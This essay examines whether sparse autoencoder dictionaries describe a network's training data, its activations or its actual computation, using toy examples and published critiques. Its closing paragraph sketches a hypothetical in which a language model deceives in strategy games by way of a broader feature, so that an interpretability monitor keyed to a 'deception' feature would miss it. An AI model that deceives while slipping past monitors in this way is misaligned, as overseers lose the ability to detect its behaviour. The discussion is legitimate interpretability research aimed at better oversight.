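# Do Sparse Dictionaries Describe the Data or the Network's Computation?

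## Sparse dictionaries and the question of what they idealize

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity, so that a few of them, suitably scaled, add up to roughly the activity that any given input produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its results, use these dictionaries to turn long lists of numbers with no evident meaning into short lists of items that a person may be able to name. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns by reproducing the network's activity. An SAE simplifies on purpose, but researchers disagree about whether it simplifies the network's computation or the text that passed through the network during the SAE's training.

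### Layers, the residual stream and activations

Most dictionaries of this kind describe transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It first assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then revises the vector in a series of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this in two steps, here with h for the vector that enters the layer and a rescaling step left out:

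h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far, so one can ask what a single part contributed.

The MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ hold weights, numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. Here σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The vector that σ outputs is usually much longer than h′, and its entries are the MLP's neurons.

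An activation is the vector the network computes at a given place for a given input. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this research, the residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position. The activations change with every token, even though the network uses the same weights for every text.

### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, which makes an activation hard to interpret neuron by neuron. The superposition hypothesis is a proposed explanation. It holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder be able to recover the value of each property to a stated accuracy.

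A case in two dimensions, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows how this can work. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose only the first property is present, at strength 1, so the activation is (1, 0). To test for each property, we take the inner product of the activation and that property's direction, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the output is exactly right, with the first property at strength 1 and the others absent. Three properties therefore fit into two dimensions, as long as they rarely occur together. If all three occur at equal strength, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish that activation from one in which no property is present.

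Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as Shi and colleagues point out, they can also arise without any overlap. If two properties are stored along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both properties. Dictionary research also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. Barez and colleagues consider both hypotheses unproven assumptions and regard the linear one as an approximation that holds in some settings. An SAE might be useful even if superposition is false. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would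 be useful in its own right, even if it missed some of the model's computation.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The method is older than its present use. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers long ago looked for large dictionaries from which a few elements at a time would rebuild a natural image or another signal. An SAE applies the same idea to activations. Where classical methods search afresh for the right coefficients for each signal, an SAE learns an encoder that computes them in one step. For an activation x,

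z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, produces a long vector z with one entry per dictionary element, and most entries are zero. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each column of W_dec by its entry in z and sums the results to produce the reconstruction x̂. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the word "feature" only for these learned elements, which distinguishes the claim that a dictionary contains a certain direction from the easily confused claim that the network uses it.

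Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so as to lower, on average over a large collection of activations, the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The dictionary columns must have length 1, because otherwise lengthening a column and shrinking its entry in z would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

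With the three directions above as the dictionary, the offsets at zero, λ = 1 and an encoder that forms the three inner products, the activation (1, 0) gives z = (1, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1, 0). The squared error is 0 and the penalty is 1, so the loss is 1. If the encoder instead gives z = (½, 0, 0), the reconstruction becomes (½, 0), the squared error rises to ¼, the penalty falls to ½, and the loss falls to ¾. The less accurate reconstruction has the lower loss even though a perfect one is available, and ½ is the value that minimizes the loss for this activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the same one-feature case to illustrate this effect, called shrinkage, and they designed a variant of the SAE to avoid it.

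Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at once. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small with 46,080 dictionary elements, sixty for each of the 768 dimensions. About 26,000 of these elements were still in use at the end of training. The L0 was 69.4, so the SAE used about 69 features on average to approximate each 768-dimensional activation.

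Two measures of error recur in the debate. Mean squared error is the reconstruction term of the loss, averaged over many activations, and it measures error at only one place in the network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the network's output changes. If the original network gives a token t the probability p(t), and the network with x̂ in place of x gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum of p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree. If the original network gives two tokens 50% each and the altered network gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.14 with natural logarithms. Reconstructions with the same mean squared error can have different KL divergences, since later layers may respond strongly to an error along one direction and hardly at all to an error of the same length along another. Braun and colleagues suspect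 that such mismatches are common, and they warn that a feature's effect on mean squared error may correlate only weakly with its importance for the network's performance.

As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states, the reconstruction term requires the features in the sparse code to also be present in the activations. This constrains how the dictionary relates to the activations, but it doesn't determine what the later layers do with them.

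### Idealization and its target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes an idealized model as one that deliberately simplifies or distorts something complicated to make it easier to handle or understand. Physicists, for example, reason about frictionless planes, and economists about agents who know everything. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the thing itself, from an idealization, which introduces a second system, real or imaginary, that stands for the first. To use the encyclopedia's example, "the period of the pendulum on the wall is roughly two seconds" is an approximation. Calculating the period by assuming a bob with no size on a string with no mass is an idealization, because the calculation is about a different, imaginary pendulum.

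An SAE involves both approximation and idealization. The reconstruction x̂ approximates x, and the squared error measures how closely. The idealization is the supposition that the network's state is exactly what the decoder outputs, a sum of items from a finite list, with only a few present at a time, each contributing along its own fixed direction, and nothing left over. When researchers replace x with x̂ and run the later layers on it, as they do to compute the KL divergence, they actually create Norton's second system, a network with the remainder x − x̂ removed.

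Each of these assumptions can be false of the network. The researcher chooses the length of the list, and nobody knows how many properties a given layer represents. The penalty produces sparsity whether or not the network's own representation is sparse. As for the fixed directions, Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which language models represent days, months and years as points on a circle within a plane. A dictionary can represent a circle only in pieces, with separate directions for different parts of it. Whether the circle is basic or itself a by-product of simpler directions is still in dispute.

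None of this counts against SAEs by itself, since every idealization distorts something. Whether a particular distortion is harmless depends on the target, the part or aspect of the world that the model is supposed to represent. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel matches the real car's shape but not its material, which doesn't matter to an engineer studying air resistance. Suppose that a dictionary leaves out a direction along which the activations vary widely but to which no later layer responds. The omission is a large gap if the target is the activations, but not if the target is how the network arrives at its output.

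*The Role of Target Systems in Scientific Practice*, a dissertation in the philosophy of science, treats targets as real parts of the world that scientists pick out by partitioning and abstraction. On this view, two researchers could train the same kind of dictionary on the same layer with different targets in mind.

### Activations come from data and weights together

The choice of target would matter little if the activations at a layer were a plain record of the network's workings. They are not. Write s for the input and g₁, g₂ and so on for the successive layers. The activation after layer l is then

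x = g_l(… g₂(g₁(s)) …)

The functions g contain the weights, and s comes from a body of text. An SAE learns from a large collection of such x, so every regularity in that collection, such as which values are common or which rise and fall together, depends on both the text and the layers below. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases its criticism on this. It argues that activations are transformed samples of the data and can carry structure from the data that the network never uses.

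An example with two numbers shows why we cannot tell from the activations alone how much of their structure comes from the data and how much from the network's computation. Let the inputs be pairs (s₁, s₂) of jointly normal numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In network A, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, and the layer passes them on unchanged. In network B, they are independent in the data, and the layer outputs (s₁, 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂). The second output of B has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first, so the activations of A and B have exactly the same distribution. The correlation comes entirely from the data in A and from the weights in B. Any method that receives only the activations, such as an SAE trained on reconstruction, must treat the two networks alike.

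*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes a related limit. If two true features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the plane above, if d₁ and d₂ always occur together at equal strength, every activation is a multiple of d₁ + d₂, and a dictionary with that one direction reconstructs it perfectly with one active feature instead of two. Whether they always occur together may depend only on which texts the researcher chose to run through the network.

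An SAE also reflects what the network does to the data, so it does not describe the data alone. A layer that multiplies a quantity by zero removes it from all later layers, and a layer that amplifies a faint difference makes it prominent for any method that minimizes squared error. The network's weights were themselves learned from training data, though the text researchers use to collect activations may not resemble that data.

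### What a dictionary could be about

A sparse dictionary could be meant to describe at least five things. The first is the data, in which case the features record regularities in the text and the network is only a means of finding them. The second is the activations at a given layer, however the text and the weights combine to produce them, and the natural measure of failure is then reconstruction error. The third is the network's output. On this view, a dictionary is wrong only where replacing the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ changes the predicted probabilities, and end-to-end SAEs are trained to keep that change small. The fourth is the input-output map of an MLP layer, which transcoders learn to reproduce using a few active features. The fifth is the mechanism in the weights, meaning the steps by which the network gets from input to output. A dictionary can misdescribe those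 steps even if every output is correct.

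## The case for describing the activations

In reconstruction training, an SAE is scored only on how well it reproduces the activations, but people who train SAEs usually want to learn about the network. They have several reasons to expect that a good description of the activations will also help them understand the network, though some are much stronger than others.

### Everything the later layers can use

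Cut a transformer after some layer. Everything above the cut computes the output from the residual stream at that point and from nothing else. With x₁, …, x_k for the activations at the k positions of a text, and F for all the remaining layers together,

output = F(x₁, …, x_k)

Two different texts that produce the same activations at every position produce the same output. A dictionary that reproduced those activations exactly would therefore capture everything the later layers use.

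This holds only for the residual stream, and only for all positions together, because attention in a later layer can move information from earlier tokens. The neurons of a single MLP are not sufficient in the same way, because the residual stream also carries information around the MLP. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, so one of its criteria for a good dictionary is that the features explain much of what the MLP layer does.

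No actual SAE reproduces its activations exactly. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the method, attributes the error to the push for sparsity. Without that push, an SAE with more features than dimensions could learn to copy its input, which would not help anyone interpret the activations. The error can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with an SAE's reconstruction, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

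A defender can reply that better dictionaries will reduce the output error. If the later layers magnify any change in the activations by at most a factor of K, the output error is at most K times the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖, so it goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. But this bound may be too loose to be useful while the reconstruction is imperfect. If K = 100, a reconstruction error of 0.01 still allows an output error of 1.

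Sufficiency has a more serious limit, which would remain even with a perfect reconstruction. A description that contains everything the network uses may also contain things it doesn't use, and it may not divide up the activation in a way that matches the steps later layers take. The input text is sufficient, since the output is a function of it, but a complete description of the text wouldn't describe the network. The plain list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream is sufficient too. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight on sparsity, they found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no sharp bend in the curve. They read this as some evidence that no single correct sparse decomposition exists.

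### What training puts into the activations

The activations have one advantage over the text: training has shaped the layers that produce them. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the prediction loss. For the lower layers, it works out that direction by way of the upper ones. Take a layer that computes x = Ws from its input s, and let g be the vector that gives the change in the loss for a small change in each entry of x. Since x affects the loss only through the later layers, g depends on what those layers do with x. A training step of size η replaces W with

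W − η g sᵀ

The lower layer thus comes to write what the upper layers can turn into better predictions.

Suppose that throughout training no later layer responds to some direction u. Then u · g = 0 for every input, and the gradient step leaves uᵀW, the part of W that writes along u, unchanged. Training therefore builds no structure along directions that later layers don't respond to, which is a reason to expect that organized structure in the activations has some use.

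By the same equation, however, the gradient doesn't remove anything along u. The weights that write along u keep their random initial values, so they pass on a random mixture of the input, along with any regularities in it. But many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would gradually reduce these leftover values.

The residual stream leaves another kind of remnant because each part of the network adds its result to a running sum. A quantity that layer 3 computed and layer 4 used is still present at layer 9 unless some part in between has subtracted it. An SAE at layer 9 may well find that quantity. The feature would then reflect something the network used, consistent with the argument, but that use would have ended five layers earlier.

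Bricken and colleagues avoided some classical dictionary methods, which search at length for the best coefficients, because they worried that these methods are "too strong" and could recover features that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating overlapping features. If so, a later layer could extract the SAE's features, though it remains open whether any later layer does.

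### Structure shared by the data and the network

A language model can lower its loss by learning any regularity in text that helps predict the next token. So if an SAE finds a regularity in the activations, there is a fair chance that the model learned it, which makes the contrast between describing the data and describing the network somewhat less sharp.

There is a precedent in neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals each respond to a small patch of the visual field, and respond most strongly to patterns of a particular orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether these properties would emerge in a code for natural images that had to preserve the information in the image and be sparse. They cut ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest into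 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and fitted a dictionary of 192 patterns by minimizing the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity spread over many patterns. An SAE is fitted in the same way, except that it also learns an encoder.

After training on about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns were localized, oriented and tuned to one scale. They covered a band of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of which resembled no known cell. Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from known sparse components, and their method recovered the components even when they overlapped.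 In a follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they studied dictionaries with more elements than dimensions, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as the problem an SAE has to solve.

Olshausen and Field fit their dictionary to the data alone, without any brain recordings. It still resembled part of a system that processes such data, as one would expect if the data's structure had shaped both. They acknowledge that the resemblance has limits, since their account doesn't cover the simple cells' sensitivity to the direction of movement or the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway.

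The same result can support the critics' case. Images alone yield edge-like patterns, so finding edges in a dictionary trained on a visual system's activity would not show that the system contributed them. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of SAEs, mentions early SAEs trained directly on images, such as handwritten digits, that learned edges with no other network involved. A feature that makes sense to people is therefore weak evidence about the network.

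This gap would close if, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features". They cite experiments and theory as evidence that reconstruction with a sparsity penalty can recover the vectors that generated such sums. This is a strong result if the assumption holds, but the method would recover sparse regularities in the text just as well.

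A network of finite size also cannot learn all the structure in its data. The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied had a single layer and trained on 100 billion tokens. It cannot have learned every regularity in that text, and the text it failed to learn from still affected its activations. The argument from shared structure is therefore probabilistic. It is most persuasive for common regularities that help prediction a great deal, and presumably more persuasive for large models than for small ones. It gives little assurance about a rare regularity in a small model.

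Agreement between networks doesn't settle the question either. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting point. The first network has a feature that responds to Arabic script, and they found a feature in the second whose activity correlated with it at 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. They think such matches suggest that features exist in some sense beyond individual models, but they take no position on whether a model is composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. Both transformers learned from the same dataset, so dictionaries that described only that dataset would also agree.

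### Effects on the output as an independent check

Bricken and colleagues grant that the features of an SAE "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", and they test for this after training. Reconstruction training doesn't use a feature's effect on the network's output, so measuring that effect provides independent evidence. The evidence would not be independent if the dictionary had been fitted to the output.

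The Arabic feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* passes the test well. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Removing the feature's contribution from the MLP activations of a sample text made the network worse at predicting every Arabic-script token in it. The paper studies it and a few other features in detail because they were easy to analyze, so this feature's success is weak evidence about the typical feature.

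Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to test whether SAE directions isolate a behaviour better than other directions do. The behaviour was indirect object identification. In a sentence where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the experiment on layer 11 of the 24 layers of Pythia-410M, with dictionaries trained on about 7 million activations from general text.

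1. Run the model on a target sentence in which another name, say Vanessa, replaces Bob. Record its output and the strength c̄_j of each feature j at each position.
2. Run the model on the original sentence up to layer 11 and record the strengths c_j.
3. Choose a set S of features and shift each activation by the differences, where f_j is the direction of feature j:

x′ = x + Σ_{j in S} (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

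4. Run the remaining layers on x′ and compute the KL divergence between the resulting output and the output for the target sentence.

A feature with strength 2 in the original and 5 in the target thus adds three times its direction. To decide which features to shift first, the researchers used an existing search algorithm that ranks them by how much each reduces the divergence, averaged over 50 examples. They repeated the procedure with principal components and with a dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty, giving each its own ranking.

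The sparse dictionaries came closer to the target output than PCA did, with fewer shifted features and smaller changes to the activations. Cunningham and colleagues show this advantage as curves and don't give a single number for it. The dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible, not just training an autoencoder.

With sparser dictionaries, the edited activation also ended up further from the target, even when many features were shifted. This is because shifting every feature gives x′ = x̂_target + (x − x̂), which keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct in the original sentence. A full set of principal components has no reconstruction error.

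In 2023 this was early causal evidence that directions learned without reference to the output could still pick out what affects it. But it came from one simple task, and the comparison was with PCA, which nobody expected to find the units a network computes with. It is also easier for a feature to affect the output than to match one of those units. Suppose the later layers depend only on the first coordinate of an activation, and a feature points along (0.6, 0.8). Removing that feature at strength 1 lowers the first coordinate by 0.6, even though the feature's larger component, 0.8, has no effect on those layers. Cunningham and colleagues' proposals for future work included training on the change in the model's output instead of on reconstruction.

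### Describing a representation without asserting a mechanism

Olah (2025) gives the most recent and most modest defence in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. He says that researchers, himself included, underrated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models a representation, whereas a transcoder models a computation. With a representation, "much can be forgiven", because the features are only a basis for writing down the activations. If each feature has one meaning and together they account for the activations, they are a valid way to understand what the activations contain. The network's computation may be hard to follow in that basis, but "you won't be misled". A transcoder can have equally clear features and a low error on ordinary text while computing its outputs differently from the original layer, and the two may give different outputs on unusual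 inputs.

Olah separates two complaints that critics often conflate. One is that a description gets the mechanism wrong, and the other is that it is correct but needlessly complicated. The second can be made against a dictionary that breaks a continuous quantity into many separate features, and Olah thinks such complexity makes the network harder to understand. He called the note informal and very preliminary, and asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. His warning about transcoders rests on a toy experiment in which a transcoder learned a mechanism that the original layer did not have. His reassurance about representations, which is the part that defends SAEs, is an experienced researcher's judgement that the note does not test.

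The contrast holds as long as one claims no more than the dictionary provides. In the two networks described earlier, the paired numbers have a correlation of 0.8, which comes from the data in one network and from the weights in the other. An SAE that registers this correlation is correct for both. A reader would be wrong only to conclude from it that the network produced the correlation. But researchers often want to draw conclusions of this kind. Bricken and colleagues, for example, hope to use dictionaries to show that a network is using a given property of the data to produce its output on a specific example. Reconstruction can supply a candidate for that property, but evidence that the network uses it has to come from the later layers.

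## The case for describing only what the network uses

If we can tell whether a network uses a feature only by looking at its later layers, a dictionary trained without them may contain features the network doesn't use. The January 2025 Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this argument against every method that breaks up the activations of one layer in isolation. Its main example is SAEs, but it also includes PCA and the inspection of single neurons.

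### Features of the activations and features of the model

The post distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help explain the statistical structure of a layer's activity, and one way to define them is as the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the units that the network uses in its computation. The post defines them using a hypothetical graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever an earlier feature helps to compute a later one. The features of the model are those that make this graph as simple as possible, with few edges and separate modules for circuits that do different jobs.

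These definitions can pick out different units even in a tiny network. In the post's first example, every input is a pair (x, y) on a complicated curve, and the network doesn't use the relationship between x and y. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 1 and the network computes x + 2y. If the data are 1,000 equally likely points on the circle, identifying a point by its position on the circle takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Recording x and y separately to a similar precision takes about twice as many. The shortest description of the data therefore uses the circle, whereas the graph of the computation needs only the nodes x and y, with one edge from each to the output.

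An SAE with enough features could assign a direction to each short arc of the circle. The argument that training aligns activations with their use doesn't rule this out, because the network responds to both x and y, and the only thing it doesn't use is the relationship between them. A test of causal effect wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a feature can affect the output without being one of the network's units. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) requires researchers making any causal claim to intervene on the feature and measure the change in the model. A feature for the arc around (0.6, 0.8) would pass, because removing it at strength 1 changes the output from 2.2 to 0. Yet the network applies the same formula to (3, −1), which is far from the circle.

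A finite network cannot learn every such relationship in real text, so the post concludes that fully understanding a network's activations may be substantially harder than understanding what the network does.

The definition of model features is the looser of the two. A graph with one node for each layer's entire state has very few edges and explains nothing, so the definition also needs a limit on how complicated a node or an edge may be. The post specifies "meaningfully separate modules" but doesn't explain how to recognize them. It offers both definitions as possible ways to make an intuition precise. Nobody could yet compute the simplest graph of a large language model.

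### One curve, two dictionaries

Even when a network uses some structure, an SAE may divide it up differently. The post's second example is a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features covers the curve in tiny segments, with only a few features active at any point. The later layers use 100 directions of their own, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does but a few crucial parts more finely.

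Suppose the curve is 100 units long and the SAE spreads its features evenly, five to a unit. The network has 100 directions, with 60 in one crucial stretch of 10 units and 40 in the remaining 90. That is six directions per unit in the crucial stretch, so the SAE is coarser there despite having five times as many features overall. The activations alone don't show that the stretch is crucial, because its importance depends on what the later layers do with it.

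Curves of this general kind exist in real networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) credits Yedidia with discovering that the vectors GPT-2 learned for token positions form a helix. According to the Apollo Research post, SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before its first layer find a set of features that covers this curve in pieces. This shows how the SAEs represent position, but not which directions the later layers use for it, or whether they use discrete directions at all. The post also calls position an easy case because a researcher can guess the curve in advance, which will rarely be possible in other cases.

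### Colour and shape

The third example is a layer that represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. The later layers use colour and shape separately. Give blue, red, square and circle one coordinate each, so that a blue square is

(1, 0, 1, 0)

A dictionary with a separate feature for each colour and each shape represents this activation with two active features, both at strength 1. A dictionary with one composed feature per object uses only one, the direction (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 at strength √2. Both dictionaries have four elements and reconstruct all four objects perfectly. The composed set has a lower L0 and a lower sparsity penalty, about 1.41λ compared with 2λ, so SAE training favours it, and a larger λ widens the gap.

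An SAE's simple encoder can produce the composed code. For each object direction d, it can compute ReLU(2d · x − √2), which gives √2 for the matching object and 0 for the other three.

Sparsity doesn't always favour composed features. Suppose k colours and k shapes are present at once, and a composed feature is active whenever both its colour and its shape are present. Then 2k separate features are active, compared with k² composed ones. A reply in the discussion under the post gives an example with two factors, each with nine elements, three of which are active. The 18 separate features then have an L0 of 6, and the 81 composed features have an L0 of 9.

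| Active per factor, k | L0, separate (2k) | L0, composed (k²) | Penalty ÷ λ, separate | Penalty ÷ λ, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4.24 |

The preference reverses above k = 2 if sparsity is measured by L0, the number of active features, but the last two columns show that this depends on the measure used. If the nine composed features have equal strength when k = 3, each has strength √2/3, and their total is 4.24, still below the 6 of the separate features. An SAE that limits the number of active features would then favour the separate set, but one with the ordinary penalty on total strength could still favour the composed set if its dictionary were large enough for all 81 elements.

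None of these counts depends on what the later layers do. One network might use color and shape separately, with one neuron that responds to red and another that responds to circles. A second network with the same activations might use a composed feature, with a neuron that computes ReLU(red + circle − 1), which is 1 for a red circle and 0 for the other three objects.

Composed features can be useful to a network. The post took its example from Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability. The note discusses a code with one neuron for each pair of shape and colour, and points out that it can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle together with a blue square. With separate features for shape and colour, that scene activates red, blue, circle and square, and so does a scene with a red square and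 a blue circle. A network that has to distinguish these scenes needs more than the separate features. Always preferring the factored description would therefore be the wrong way to fix SAEs.

Experiments on toy data had raised the same worry a year earlier. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, a February 2024 forum post, argued that an SAE may learn combinations of the true features because the combinations are sparser on average. The following month, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported that SAEs did so, and that the result largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples contained a single true feature. This evidence is weaker than it first appeared. After a critic worked through the mathematics, the second post's author conceded that the first dataset's actual features were not the ones intended, so the SAE had not learned composed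 features there. The second dataset filled a square uniformly, and the author had taken the sides as the true features. The critic noted that the principal directions were the diagonals, so researchers could disagree about which features were the true ones even in data they had made themselves.

As a partial remedy, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proposes a measure for choosing an SAE's L0. It finds that an SAE mixes correlated features when L0 is too low and also mixes features when L0 is too high. In toy models, the measure finds the correct L0. In SAEs for language models, it agrees with the L0 at which a few features best predict labelled properties of the text. This is useful for finding features that match such properties, but it doesn't test whether later layers use those features.

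### Ten neurons and one useful direction

The fourth example shows how a network can fill its activations with structure that it needs for a calculation but never uses afterwards. An MLP takes one number x, passes it through ten ReLU neurons, and adds up the results with fixed weights to approximate x². For x between −5 and 5, the positive half of such a network could be

ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) + 2ReLU(x − 3) + 2ReLU(x − 4)

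with five more neurons that do the same for −x. At x = 3 the five neurons shown give 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the other five give 0, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The result is exact at whole numbers and at most ¼ too high between them.

If a is the vector of the ten neuron outputs and v is the vector of the ten output weights, (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2), then the network's output is v · a, which depends only on the component of a along v. An activation vector whose first entry is 9 and whose other entries are zero would give the same output as the one for x = 3. As x changes, the activations vary in all ten dimensions, including the nine perpendicular to v that have no effect on the output. Nothing about fitting an SAE to these activations singles out v.

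A commenter under the Apollo Research post tried this with PCA, using code that a language model had written. The second principal component came fairly close to x², but the commenter did not find it an especially helpful interpretation of the network. Another commenter obtained similar results and then pointed out that gradients recover v exactly. With the squared error (v · a − x²)² as the loss, the gradient with respect to the neuron outputs is

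g = 2(v · a − x²) v

This is a multiple of v for every input, so a PCA of the gradients returns the direction that the network uses.

One could object that v can be read directly off the output weights. The post responds with a larger case, an MLP whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and write the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. Each function needs ten neurons, so each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average. The functions' ten-dimensional subspaces must overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters later. The output weights form a large matrix in which none of these directions stands out. An SAE's features might still look meaningful, because features for the same function would tend to activate on related texts. A researcher might notice the problem only after finding that these features interact with the next layer in very complicated ways.

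The numbers in this case are hypothetical. They show how an SAE could produce interpretable but misleading features, though not how often it does.

### The loss leaves out the later layers

The four examples have a common cause. Write G for the layers below an SAE, so that x = G(s), and F, as before, for the layers above it. The SAE's loss consists of the squared error ‖G(s) − x̂‖² and the sparsity penalty, and F appears in neither. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) likewise describes the SAE objective as a statement about one layer's activations in isolation. Suppose a researcher keeps the lower half of a language model and retrains the upper half to rate film reviews. An SAE trained at the boundary on the same texts has the same training problem before and after the change, so it learns the same dictionary. It would learn that dictionary even if the researcher replaced the upper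 half with a function that returns the same answer for every input, so that the network used nothing in the activations.

Here, "the same dictionary" means the same apart from chance differences between training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP of the language model Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between SAEs that differed in their random starting point. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warned that the same SAE trained twice on the same model and data might yield different concepts. But the random starting point contains no information about F either. Retraining the upper half changes neither the loss nor the range of dictionaries that training is likely to produce.

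This argument shows that the later layers cannot influence which features the SAE chooses. The SAE may still find the right features for a particular network if training has made the structure of the activations match how the network uses them, but researchers would have to examine F to find out.

Dhor and Chen give a theoretical reason to expect some mismatch between the structure of the data and the network's computation. They model the step from one layer to the next as a linear map acting on chosen functions of the activation, and study the directions that this map only stretches or shrinks. They prove that unless these directions are perpendicular, the directions with the most variance cannot coincide with those that carry information across layers. In their experiments, however, the directions from the linear map did worse than principal components at predicting how interventions would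 affect indirect object identification, so taking the next layer into account does not by itself guarantee a better explanation of behaviour.

### Does the network represent a giraffe?

An earlier forum discussion of SAEs contains a less mathematical version of the argument, based on a hypothetical network that draws animals on request. The network's first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to compute which shapes to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers, over requests for many different animals, might find a feature for "giraffe" and another for "elephant". A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers use only the fifty numbers, not the category of giraffes.

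The example also includes a way to distinguish the two descriptions. Someone could set the fifty numbers by hand to values that suit a unicorn, and the network would draw one even if its training data contained no unicorns. We could predict this from the fifty numbers but not from a list of animals.

A related forum post gives a hypothetical example of how this kind of mistake could matter in practice. An SAE trained on a language model's play in strategy games finds a feature for strategic deception, but the network uses a broader feature for power dynamics, which happened to lead to deception in those games. A monitor that watches the SAE's feature could miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings.

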